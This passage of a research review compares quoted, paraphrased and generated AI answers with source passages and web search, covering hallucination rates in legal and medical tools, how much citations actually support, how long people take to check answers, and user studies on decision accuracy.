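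This zero was measured, unlike the air passenger chatbot's, but from only 22 answers, so the Wilson interval runs up to about 15%. The researchers counted only statements that risked medical harm. They classed a hedged remark that garlic is "said to have" cancer-preventive effects as unclear, but counted a confident recommendation of a mushroom against cancer as a hallucination. About two thirds of the hallucinations contained plain errors, such as hospitals that do not exist. The rest made confident claims without medical evidence. Such claims could harm a patient choosing a treatment as much as false ones.

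### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

Developers have since replaced the models in all these tests. Later measurements suggest that models now contradict their sources less often, but those measurements do not show a similar decline in unsupported statements.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed answers from eight systems to 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into single factual claims and counted those that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, had at least one such claim in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers. Systems built on a small Llama model reached 48% and 46%.

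In GPT-5's GDPR answers, 1.5% of claims were faulty, but 20% of answers contained at least one faulty claim. The answers averaged about 18 claims each, and if errors were independent, a 1.5% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 24% of answers. A very accurate model can therefore still produce many answers with a mistake, and the reader doesn't know which claim to check. Answer length may also have contributed to Westlaw's high error rate in 2024, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

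Das and colleagues repeated part of the test with 142 questions written by a legal expert. On the GDPR questions with keyword search, GPT-5's answers contradicted the evidence 13% of the time and GPT-4's 20%. When unsupported claims were also counted, the rates were 23% for GPT-5 and 18% for GPT-4. GPT-4's combined rate is lower than its rate for contradictions alone, which would be impossible if the combined measure included every contradiction, so the two measures are best read separately. The results only tentatively suggest that GPT-5 contradicts the evidence less often than GPT-4 but adds more unsupported claims.

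Oumi, a company that develops hallucination-detection software, tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, for *The New York Times*. It used short factual questions from a public set of about 4,000. In early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 model wrote the summaries, about 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Here too, accuracy improved between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

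The figures for support probably exaggerate the problem, because Oumi compared each summary only with the fragments Google's links pointed to, and the model may have used other parts of the page. AI models did most of the grading, and Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. These objections apply less to the change between the two versions, because Oumi tested both the same way.

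Unsupported claims also seem more likely to be false. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations donated by 613 people and a controlled test with 1,000 opening prompts selected from users' conversations. At least 15–20% of the claims in answers that used web search had no support in any page the assistant cited or retrieved. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation. AI models assigned the scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

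There seems to be no independent repeat of the 2024 test of commercial legal tools. Vals AI, an evaluation company, tested several legal research products in July 2025, but the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Alexi, a participating vendor, reported 80% accuracy for its tool and 71% for the lawyers in the comparison. Although Alexi was reporting its own success, the lawyers' score shows that people who research the law themselves also make mistakes.

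Court records show that the errors continue, though not how common they are. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* cites an April 2026 decision in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. Showing the relevant passage might have exposed that error, which a link to the genuine case would not have done.

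There seems to be no count of wrong answers as direct as the cancer study's for medical assistants built on 2026 models. Ren's app for nurse-midwives is recent, but it uses a small model chosen to run on a phone, so we can infer little from it about how the largest models would perform.

### When the documents lack the answer

The remaining errors are concentrated in certain kinds of question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that large models generally answer well when the retrieved text contains everything they need. They do worse when the text is on topic but insufficient. One example is the question of which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is matches the question closely but doesn't answer it.

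Retrieved passages that lack the information needed to answer a question can lead to more wrong answers than no passages at all. Google's open model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that the extra text makes models more confident, so they guess instead of declining to answer. Gemma and the other models in that study are now old, but Demir found a similar tendency in October 2026.

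Demir gave language models passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and asked them to choose which of five statements described that case's holding (what the court decided). In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct statement with one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. Six low-cost models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They worked from a fixed list, without retrieval and at low reasoning settings, so these are not error rates for legal assistants. The results do suggest that models often choose a near match when the right authority is missing.

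Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also rejected every option in 26% of the items that included the correct holding. As with the cancer chatbots, fewer errors came with more unanswered questions.

Questions with a false premise also lead to wrong answers, though the evidence is mixed on whether they do so more often than other questions. Das and colleagues asked how the GDPR requires organizations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. On the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions and 16% of its answers to general ones. But the same system did not hallucinate on any of the 13 false-premise questions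 in the main test, and Magesh and colleagues found that the commercial tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other type.

A passage-only tool would not invent a registry. It would probably show the GDPR's rules on assessments, and the reader would have to notice that none of them mentions a registry. Its search can also return near matches. It is easy to see that the passage in the room 404 example names no laboratory, but a missing exception to a legal rule is much harder to spot, because the rule reads as complete without it.

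## How people rate quoted and generated answers

Error counts don't measure how useful a reply is to the person who asked. In the most direct test of this, Worledge and colleagues asked people to rate replies ranging from bare source passages to freely written answers, and to check whether the cited sources supported them. People rated the freely written answers as more useful, but took up to three times as long to check a sentence in them as a sentence in a quoted answer.

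### One question, five kinds of reply

One of the test questions asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. Worledge and colleagues compare five kinds of reply, from the most extractive to the most abstractive:

- Source passages are stretches of text about the films and their directors. The reader has to find the nationalities and compare them.
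- A quoted answer strings together quotations, including that Enrique Dawi "was an Argentine film director" and that Reg Traviss "is a British film director".
- A paraphrased answer puts the same information into new words.
- An entailed answer begins with "No" and names the two directors with their nationalities.
- An abstractive answer might add something uncited, such as what else Dawi directed.

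A paraphrase and the quotations it cites must each follow from the other (Q ⇔ u, where Q is the quotations and u is the sentence citing them), while an entailed sentence only has to follow from the quotations (Q ⇒ u).

A model's output doesn't always meet these definitions. For example, GPT-4's paraphrase described Dawi as "recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema", which only implies the nationality that the question is about.

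### How the ratings worked

The 480 questions came from four sets. The first contained real Google searches, and the second contained such searches with "Explain to a third-grader" added at the front. The third contained questions that need facts from several sources, like the one about the directors. The fourth contained consumers' medical questions.

The medical and multi-step questions came with sources meant to contain the answer. The sources for the medical questions were articles from the health website WebMD. For each question in the other two sets, the team searched Google and selected ten passages of about 1,000 characters each.

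GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from these passages. The team had it write ten versions of each and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words, so 82% of the words in the chosen versions were quoted. GPT-4 then revised each quoted answer into a paraphrased, an entailed and an abstractive version. Because all five kinds of reply drew on the same quotations, differences between them mostly reflect the form of the reply rather than the quality of the search.

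Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 generated an answer without looking up sources, and Google software then searched for sources to support it. The other was Gemini, Google's public chatbot, with a feature that checks a finished answer against the web.

Thirty-one crowd workers judged the replies after passing a screening test. They rated each reply from 1 to 3 for fluency and for how useful it seemed (perceived utility). Then, for each sentence, they judged whether the cited sources supported everything in it (citation coverage) and whether each citation supported at least one claim (citation precision).

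A timer recorded how long each coverage judgement took. Because some people read faster than others, the team divided each time by that worker's average time for sentences in quoted answers. No worker checked citations for the same question in two kinds of answer, so nobody could save time by remembering a source.

### How useful people found the replies

Passages scored lowest for both fluency and perceived utility. Quoted answers scored significantly higher, and entailed answers higher still. Gemini scored about as well as the more abstractive versions. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) found a similar pattern, though it used an AI model as the judge. On biomedical questions, the judge preferred answers written from extracts 67% of the time and the extracts alone 2% of the time.

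The size of the difference is less clear. Worledge and colleagues report that perceived utility was "over 200%" higher for GPT-4's answers from memory than for the passages. On a scale from 1 to 3, one average can be at most 200% higher than another, and that would require every passage to score 1 and every GPT-4 answer to score 3.

The paper doesn't explain the calculation. The team may have shifted the scale to start at zero, in which case a rise from 1.5 to 2.6, for example, would count as 220% instead of 73%. Or they may have meant that the later score was more than 200% of the earlier one, which would be a rise of just over 100%. The ranking is credible, but the percentage isn't a reliable measure of how much more useful the written answers were.

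The rating method also put passages at a disadvantage. Workers were instructed to reserve the top score for concise replies and give the lowest to those with "too many irrelevant details". The passages averaged 236 words, compared with 57 for quoted answers and 33 for entailed ones. The workers also rated one reply from every system in the same session. The team chose this arrangement after noticing that scores for quoted answers depended on which other replies people rated alongside them. Someone using a passage-only tool has no polished answer to compare the passage with.

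Perceived utility does not measure correctness either. Worledge and colleagues point out that the workers often lacked the knowledge to check facts, and other research suggests that appearances influence such judgements. In *Search Arena* (2025), a large collection of users' votes on AI answers that draw on web search, people preferred answers with more citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random, but that trust fell when people checked the citations.

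Experiments such as *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) deliberately include errors to test whether people catch wrong answers, which is a separate question from how they rate answers.

### Support and checking time

Worledge and colleagues' counts of unsupported sentences allow a closer comparison:

| Reply | Average length (words) | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Sentences with a citation but not fully supported |
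|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added later | 34 | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 13% |

The remaining sentences had no citation. For Gemini, the paper's main results give a slightly lower figure for full support, 15%.

In the paper, coverage falls by more than half from the most extractive replies to the most abstractive, mostly for reasons other than rewording. Coverage is only five percentage points lower for entailed answers than for quoted ones. It drops sharply when a system writes first and looks for sources afterwards, mainly because many sentences then have no citation. When these systems cite the wrong source, they usually cite one that shares keywords with the sentence but doesn't support it. In one case, an explanation of plain English cited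 a style guide's advice on punctuation.

The last column matters more to a reader because a missing citation is easy to see. About two thirds of the unsupported sentences in quoted answers had no citation. In entailed answers, four out of five unsupported sentences had one, so the reader would have to compare the sentence with its source to discover that it was unsupported.

Checking a sentence against its sources took more than 40% longer when a quoted answer was paraphrased, and sentences in GPT-4's answers from memory took three times as long as quoted ones. The pattern held for sentences that their sources fully supported, so errors alone don't explain it. The number of citations explains part of it, since quoted sentences averaged 1.2 citations and those in GPT-4's answers from memory averaged 3.1. But Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took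 longer to check than any of the versions based on quotations.

Checking a whole entailed answer took about as long as checking a quoted one, or longer, even though the quoted answer had nearly twice as many words. These results are noisier because the team could include only answers with a citation in every sentence.

The workers were instructed to trust that every quotation matched its source word for word. They only had to check whether the answer took the quotation out of context, which very rarely happened. Users of a real tool can safely skip checking the wording only if software guarantees that quotations match their sources.

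The study also timed how long checking took, but not how long readers needed to work out what a passage meant for the question. It therefore can't show whether people reach a reliable conclusion faster from passages or from a written answer.

How much source text to show beside an answer is also unsettled. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people tried BLIP, a tool that finds the text behind a model's answer. They judged that it showed the right amount 82% of the time, "61% higher" than for ordinary retrieved passages. The figure for retrieved passages was therefore 21% if the 61% means percentage points, or about 51% if it means a relative increase. One participant complained that the retrieved passages looked "more like a search result" than an explanation of the answer.

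A drawback of very short citations is that a model may choose them badly. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.40 out of 1 for citation accuracy when it had to cite single sentences, and 0.68 when it could cite longer passages. The researchers did not time people checking these citations, and they regard the trade-off as an open question.

The seven systems that Worledge and colleagues compared all date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with later models. Newer systems may well have better coverage, but we can't assume so, because more than half of the correct summaries in Oumi's early 2026 test of Google's AI Overviews lacked full support. The checking times are probably less out of date, because they depend on how quickly people can compare two differently worded texts.

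### The case for writing an answer

Workers gave the top rating for utility to about three quarters of the quoted answers that Worledge and colleagues sampled. The researchers examined only the other 144, and the faults they found are the best argument for generating answers instead of quoting sources.

The most common fault was length. Among the medical answers, 25 of 129 did not get the top rating, and 80% of those were too long. The quoted answer to "How often should I check my blood sugar if I have diabetes?" has nine quotations totalling more than 140 words, including how to put a drop of blood on a test strip. The entailed version has fewer than 70 words.

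Quoted answers also tended to supply facts without stating the conclusion. About half of the low-rated answers to multi-step questions, such as the one about the film directors, had this problem. Readers can easily see that an Argentine and a Briton come from different countries, but combining a deadline in one passage with an exception in another is harder.

For the third-grader questions, the main problem was language, which made 72% of the low-rated answers unsuitable. When asked to explain the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church to a child, GPT-4 quoted a source that used "bicameral" and "synodical". A quotation can't replace these words, but the paraphrase changed "synodical" to groups of people "coming together to decide things".

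Rewriting usually fixed these faults. When a quoted answer got less than the top utility rating, its paraphrased version got the top rating 65% of the time and its entailed version 90%.

Evidence suggests that plain language improves understanding as well as ratings. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions that a language model had simplified. The 31 texts covered subjects including medicine, law and finance. People who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions and found the texts easier.

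This is stronger evidence than a utility rating because readers had to show what they had understood. The gain is small, about one extra correct answer in every 26 questions, but it is an average over many readers and subjects. It could be larger for someone who would otherwise give up on a legal text.

The rewritten examples also show how an answer can omit or change information from its source. The diabetes source begins by noting that people may need to check their blood sugar "throughout the day". The question was how often to check, but the entailed answer omits this, the most specific information about daily testing. The answer isn't dangerous, because it keeps the advice to follow the doctor's recommendation. The source also describes a continuous glucose monitor for people who choose one, whereas the answer tells the reader to "consider" one.

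The entailed answer about the Episcopal Church ends by telling the child that its members "work together to make sure everyone agrees". The cited quotation mentions only the church's emphasis on shared authority, which is not the same as agreement. Worledge and colleagues present both answers as examples of the benefits of abstraction, but a reader who saw only the answers would have no reason to suspect either change.

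An answer that draws a conclusion from the facts can also get that conclusion wrong. One entailed answer begins "Yes" and then explains that two places are not in the same country. Gemini's answer listed a director born in 1956 as older than one born in 1937. Both answers included the facts an attentive reader would need to correct them.

A quoted answer can be worse than the passages it is taken from. When GPT-4 was asked who plays Jack's mother in the television comedy *30 Rock*, it quoted a sentence beginning "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role" and never named the actress, Elaine Stritch, although her name was in one of the passages it was working from. Showing the passages themselves would have included her name, but in a longer reply. A quarter of the low-rated quoted answers to ordinary Google searches missed an answer that was in the passages.

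### What people prefer when the stakes are high

Worledge and colleagues surveyed 50 people from each of four generations, from Generation Z to the baby boomers. They asked which tool respondents would use for a personal medical issue, filing taxes, a friendly game of trivia, and explaining a complicated science topic to a niece in third grade. Respondents who chose search engines valued the variety of sources, knowing where an answer came from, and its reliability. Those who chose chatbots valued convenience and personalized answers.

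These reasons only partly support passage-only tools. Such a tool shows where its text comes from, but it searches a fixed collection, which may have far less variety than the web. The survey also offered a third choice, a hybrid of search engine and chatbot, but the team left it out of the results because few respondents had used one. Google now puts generated summaries above its search results, so many people use a hybrid without choosing to.

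People may also check less carefully than their preferences suggest. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants described checking a model's answers according to how serious a mistake could be. Some others relied on whether an answer seemed strange, which wouldn't help them catch a plausible error.

Legal professionals have more reason to want the original wording. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, interviewed 22 of them and demonstrated a skimming tool that fades the less important words in a document but keeps them all on the page. The tool is an alternative to summaries, which may omit, misrepresent or invent information. The researchers give "will" and "shall" as an example of a small difference that can matter in a legal text.

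The skimming tool addresses the most common complaint about quoted answers, that they are too long, without generating any text. Even if it fades an important exception, the reader can still find it.

### Matching the reply to the task

Worledge and colleagues recommend passages or quoted answers for lawyers looking through case materials and for doctors reading patient histories. Mistakes in this work have serious consequences, but these professionals can use the documents as they are and draw their own conclusions. Worledge and colleagues recommend abstractive answers for brainstorming or creative writing, where mistakes do little harm.

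Tasks are hardest when mistakes have serious consequences and the reader can't use the source text as written. For instance, a patient may want to understand a medical record, or a tenant may want to understand a contract. Quotation can't simplify the wording, so Worledge and colleagues recommend paraphrased or entailed answers, with an expert to check them. They concede that no current design is both useful enough and easy enough to check for such tasks.

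A stranded air passenger seems to belong in this last group and has no expert at hand. But most of the passages in Taranukhin and colleagues' chatbot come from guides written for travellers, so the guides' writers have already done some of the simplifying. Developers of passage-only tools can get part of the benefit of plain language by collecting plainly written documents, though this doesn't help when the answer depends on combining several passages.

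One tool could also use both quoted and generated text. Worledge and colleagues suggest sending health questions to a more extractive system and party planning to a more abstractive one, or quoting the critical claims in an answer and letting the model write the rest. Either approach requires the software to recognize what is critical, which can be hard. For example, a question about a missed flight can look routine until the traveller mentions a connecting trip for surgery.

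A search engine can also show sources and a summary together. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had 30 people use a social science search engine with and without a generated paragraph summarising the top five results. Average ratings for workload, usefulness, satisfaction and confidence all favoured the version with summaries, but no difference was statistically significant. Participants rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full.

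Before the experiment, three of the researchers checked ten summaries by the same model, GPT-4o mini, and judged five fully correct. The others contained unsupported descriptions or guesses about how a result related to the query, or left out results. A written summary may add less when readers already have the sources in front of them, but these participants were looking for documents to read and didn't need an answer to act on.

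## User studies that compare these tools with web search

People can like a tool's replies and still do no better with it than with Google. In a small user study by Taranukhin and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with an air passenger chatbot than with Google, but the researchers did not report whether participants' conclusions were correct. Larger experiments have measured this for chatbots that write answers, and in most of them, chatbot users did about as well as people using a search engine. In the largest medical experiment, chatbot users made equally good decisions but were worse at identifying the medical problem.

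### The air passenger study

The 15 participants had no background in language technology. Each received four air travel problems, chosen at random from a pool of 40, and looked up two with the chatbot and two with Google, in random order. A session took about 30 minutes. The problems came from posts in the Facebook group of Air Passenger Rights, the advocacy group that also wrote many of the chatbot's documents. The researchers removed personal details, had GPT-4 write variations, and reviewed the results by hand.

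After using each system, participants filled in a standard usability questionnaire. It has 30 statements in four groups, and people score each one from −3 (totally disagree) to +3 (totally agree). The usefulness statements include "It saves me time when I use it", and the satisfaction statements include "It is fun to use". The average scores were:

| | Chatbot | Google | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
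| Usefulness | 1.75 | 1.46 | +0.29 |
| Ease of use | 1.06 | 1.23 | −0.17 |
| Ease of learning | 2.18 | 2.27 | −0.09 |
| Satisfaction | 2.46 | 1.51 | +0.95 |

Only the gap in satisfaction is large. Taranukhin and colleagues point out that people already know Google well, so nearly matching it on ease of use and ease of learning is a good result for a new tool.

Participants wrote that they liked being able to describe a problem conversationally. Some found the chatbot's "direct answers" more convenient than going through search results. The chatbot only shows passages from sources, so a relevant passage apparently felt like an answer, even though the reader still had to work out whether it applied. A few participants complained that the chatbot sometimes misunderstood them or replied too generically, and that they had to rephrase or ask again.

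The researchers also compared the two systems on one conversation about a cancelled flight, a lost bag and the deadline for a luggage claim. The chatbot's top documents were relevant each time. On Google, the first relevant result was fifth for compensation for the cancellation, fourth for the lost bag and second for the deadline. This is a single example, and the Google searches were short phrases such as "lost luggage compensation", with no country or airline. The chatbot didn't need a country because its collection was mostly about Canada. A traveller who added "Canada" to the Google searches might have found the right page sooner.

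### How much the ratings support

Taranukhin and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much the scores varied between people. Because everyone rated both systems, the usual test would be:

t = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the average difference between a person's two scores, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and n is the number of people. With 15 people, t must exceed about 2.14 for significance at the 5% level. For satisfaction, s must then be below 1.7, which is plausible on this scale. For usefulness, s must be below about 0.5, so participants would have had to nearly agree on how much better the chatbot was. The difference in satisfaction is therefore probably real, but the difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance.

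The researchers conclude that the chatbot can "successfully inform passengers of their rights" and that it reduced the time and effort needed. They do not report whether participants' answers were correct or how long the searches took. The questionnaire recorded whether people felt they had saved time, but a traveller who finds an answer quickly and is satisfied with it may still be wrong about, for example, a deadline.

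No participant in the user study used a tool that generates answers, so the study can't show whether travellers would have understood their rights better or worse with a generated answer, or whether they would have preferred one. The 27.5% hallucination rate comes from a separate test.

The chatbot may have been rated higher than Google because it searched only 88 selected pages, because it split the question into sub-queries, or because it displayed passages instead of links. The choice of pages seems the most likely reason. The problems came from followers of the organization behind many of the guides, so the documents suited the questions unusually well. An ordinary search box restricted to those 88 pages might have been rated nearly as highly.

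In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of several thousand, with a chance of winning tickets to it. All groups used the same catalogue. One group had menus and a keyword box, another had a chatbot that could only suggest events from the catalogue, and a third had the menus plus a search box that used a language model. The researchers then measured how much each person valued the event they chose, using a bidding procedure that rewards honest answers.

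People with menus valued their chosen events about 12% more than people with the chatbot did, and people with both menus and a language model valued theirs about 22% more. The difference between the two menu groups was not significant. Sessions with the chatbot also took 26% longer. Results with the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were no better than with the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

Allu and Kagan give two reasons. Without a menu, people had to guess what the catalogue contained, so they searched too narrowly or for kinds of events it didn't have. They also put their effort into writing requests and then often took one of the first suggestions. People who already had a particular artist or team in mind did just as well with the chatbot.

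Choosing a concert is a matter of taste, so these results may not carry over to legal questions. But travellers often don't know what rights the rules give them, so they can't ask about them. The air passenger chatbot also starts with an empty box, and its sub-queries cover only what the traveller has typed. A list of the collection's topics beside the box might help and would require no generated text.

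### Medical decisions with a chatbot or the usual sources

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) measured people's decisions directly. Each of the 1,298 participants in the UK read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and responded as if they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

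Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%.

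The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model mentioned at least one relevant condition:

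| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy had fallen 29 percentage points by the time the model made its suggestions, and it fell at least another 31 between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

The earlier loss occurred largely because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Small differences in wording mattered too. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar terms. Both mentioned a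 terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss came from choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

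Both losses could occur with a passage-only tool. It can't search for a symptom that the user leaves out, and a reader who gets several passages on different conditions has to choose among them. The control group's result is more encouraging, because many of its members ended up reading NHS pages and the group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did. But its members could also use other sources or their own knowledge, and they were no better at deciding what to do, so the result is only indirect evidence for showing people trusted text.

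In a German trial, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*) avoided the problem of incomplete messages by giving ChatGPT the full description of each case. They showed its advice to 299 people, who had to choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Participants chose correctly 54.8% of the time before reading the advice and 54.2% afterwards. Another 301 people saw advice from Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms, and improved from 53.2% to 64.5%.

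Giving ChatGPT complete information did not improve people's decisions, though this may be partly because the generated advice was wrong. In separate interviews, people trusted Ada because of its medical knowledge base and worried about where ChatGPT's information came from. The trial had no group that used web search.

Simulated users may be a poor substitute for real people when developers test their tools. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and how well they did on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

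The models in both trials date from 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine but are unsure whether users would benefit. A model that asked better follow-up questions could prevent some of the earlier loss. No one seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested its advice on written cases but did not measure the decisions people made after reading it.

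### Everyday questions

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that shows what can happen when a generated answer is wrong. The researchers asked 90 people in the United States to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every task had a right answer. Some people used a search engine, and the rest used a tool that wrote answers with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

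On four routine comparisons, people with generated answers and people with a search engine were both right more than 90% of the time. Those with generated answers took 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. The researchers had chosen the fifth comparison because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, usually giving one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this task, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with generated answers.

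None of the participants who saw the wrong figure looked it up again, although it was strangely small for a large car. Both groups gave their tool similar scores for reliability, but people with generated answers were much more satisfied with the experience (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10). They also made more mistakes, which is a good reason not to infer from the air passenger chatbot's ratings that its users made correct decisions.

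In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers highlighted the figures the model had generated with low confidence. On the difficult task, accuracy rose from 26% without highlighting to between 53% and 58% with it, mostly because people searched again.

The tool in these experiments answered without retrieving documents, so its error rate is weak evidence about current products. The search group's 93% is more relevant to passage-only tools because it shows that ordinary people can find and compare facts in source text when they know exactly what to look for. However, a car's measurements are easier to interpret than a legal exception.

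Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, got similar results with 95 people and the same generation of model. Participants with the chatbot were faster and did about as well overall, but they were worse at checking statements from a news article, because the chatbot often failed to correct mistakes in what they typed. People with more education did better with the search engine, but this difference largely disappeared with the chatbot. If source passages also favor people with more education, a legal tool that shows only passages could help them most, even though they need it least.

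A later Australian study used tasks closer to the questions the air passenger chatbot handles. Simmich and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, gave 97 adults in Queensland eight tasks about finding health services and payments. Those using Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web and writes an answer, scored 68.2% on average, and those using Google scored 65.9%.

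Copilot's users did clearly better on two tasks. 84% correctly named the service that handles applications for care of the elderly, compared with 58% of Google's users. They also listed an average of 4.67 of the six conditions for a mobility allowance, compared with 3.43 for Google's users. Google's users appeared to do better on exact details. For example, 79% found a correct helpline number, compared with 64% of Copilot's users, though this difference could be due to chance.

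The scoring may have favoured Copilot, because its users wrote much longer responses and the researchers did not deduct points for wrong information. Someone who pasted in a long answer with five correct conditions and two invented ones would have scored five, even though the invented ones could matter a great deal to a person applying for an allowance. Participants were still more willing to adopt Google, perhaps because they were used to it.

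Other comparisons also find little difference in performance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews several, including one in which people did 24 tasks with Microsoft's Bing search engine and its chatbot. They felt more successful with the chatbot and put in less effort, but their results were no better.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) had 194 people read up on debated topics, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would learn fewer new arguments and reason less critically, but they found no significant difference in either, though a study of this size could miss a small effect. They also cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who read generated summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched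 the web.

### What "web search" now means

When Spatharioti and colleagues ran their experiment, search engines mostly returned links with short extracts from the pages. Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024, so someone who searches Google may now read a generated answer first.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied how 900 US adults browsed the web in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview only 1% of the time. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

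These figures don't prove that Overviews caused people to click less, because people may search differently when they want a quick fact, though the differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query and for individual habits. The researchers also retrieved the result pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. The 18% figure is more than a year old and may understate how common Overviews are now. In March, they appeared more often for longer searches and for questions, which people are likely to use when they describe a legal or medical problem.

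In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search result pages about publicly debated issues. AI summaries at the top of the page shifted their attitudes more than summaries in the middle did.

A control group that uses "ordinary web search" may no longer be free of AI, because search engines can show AI summaries. Bean and colleagues note that these summaries were in limited use when they collected their data in autumn 2024. If they repeated the trial now with the same instructions, many people in the control group would probably read generated medical advice. Taranukhin and colleagues do not report whether their participants saw any summaries on Google, which makes their baseline harder to interpret.

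Researchers can deal with summaries on the search results page by switching them off or recording them. Click records alone are not enough, because people can get what they need without leaving the results page. *SearchLog* (2026) presents a browser extension that saves the summaries along with the searches and clicks.

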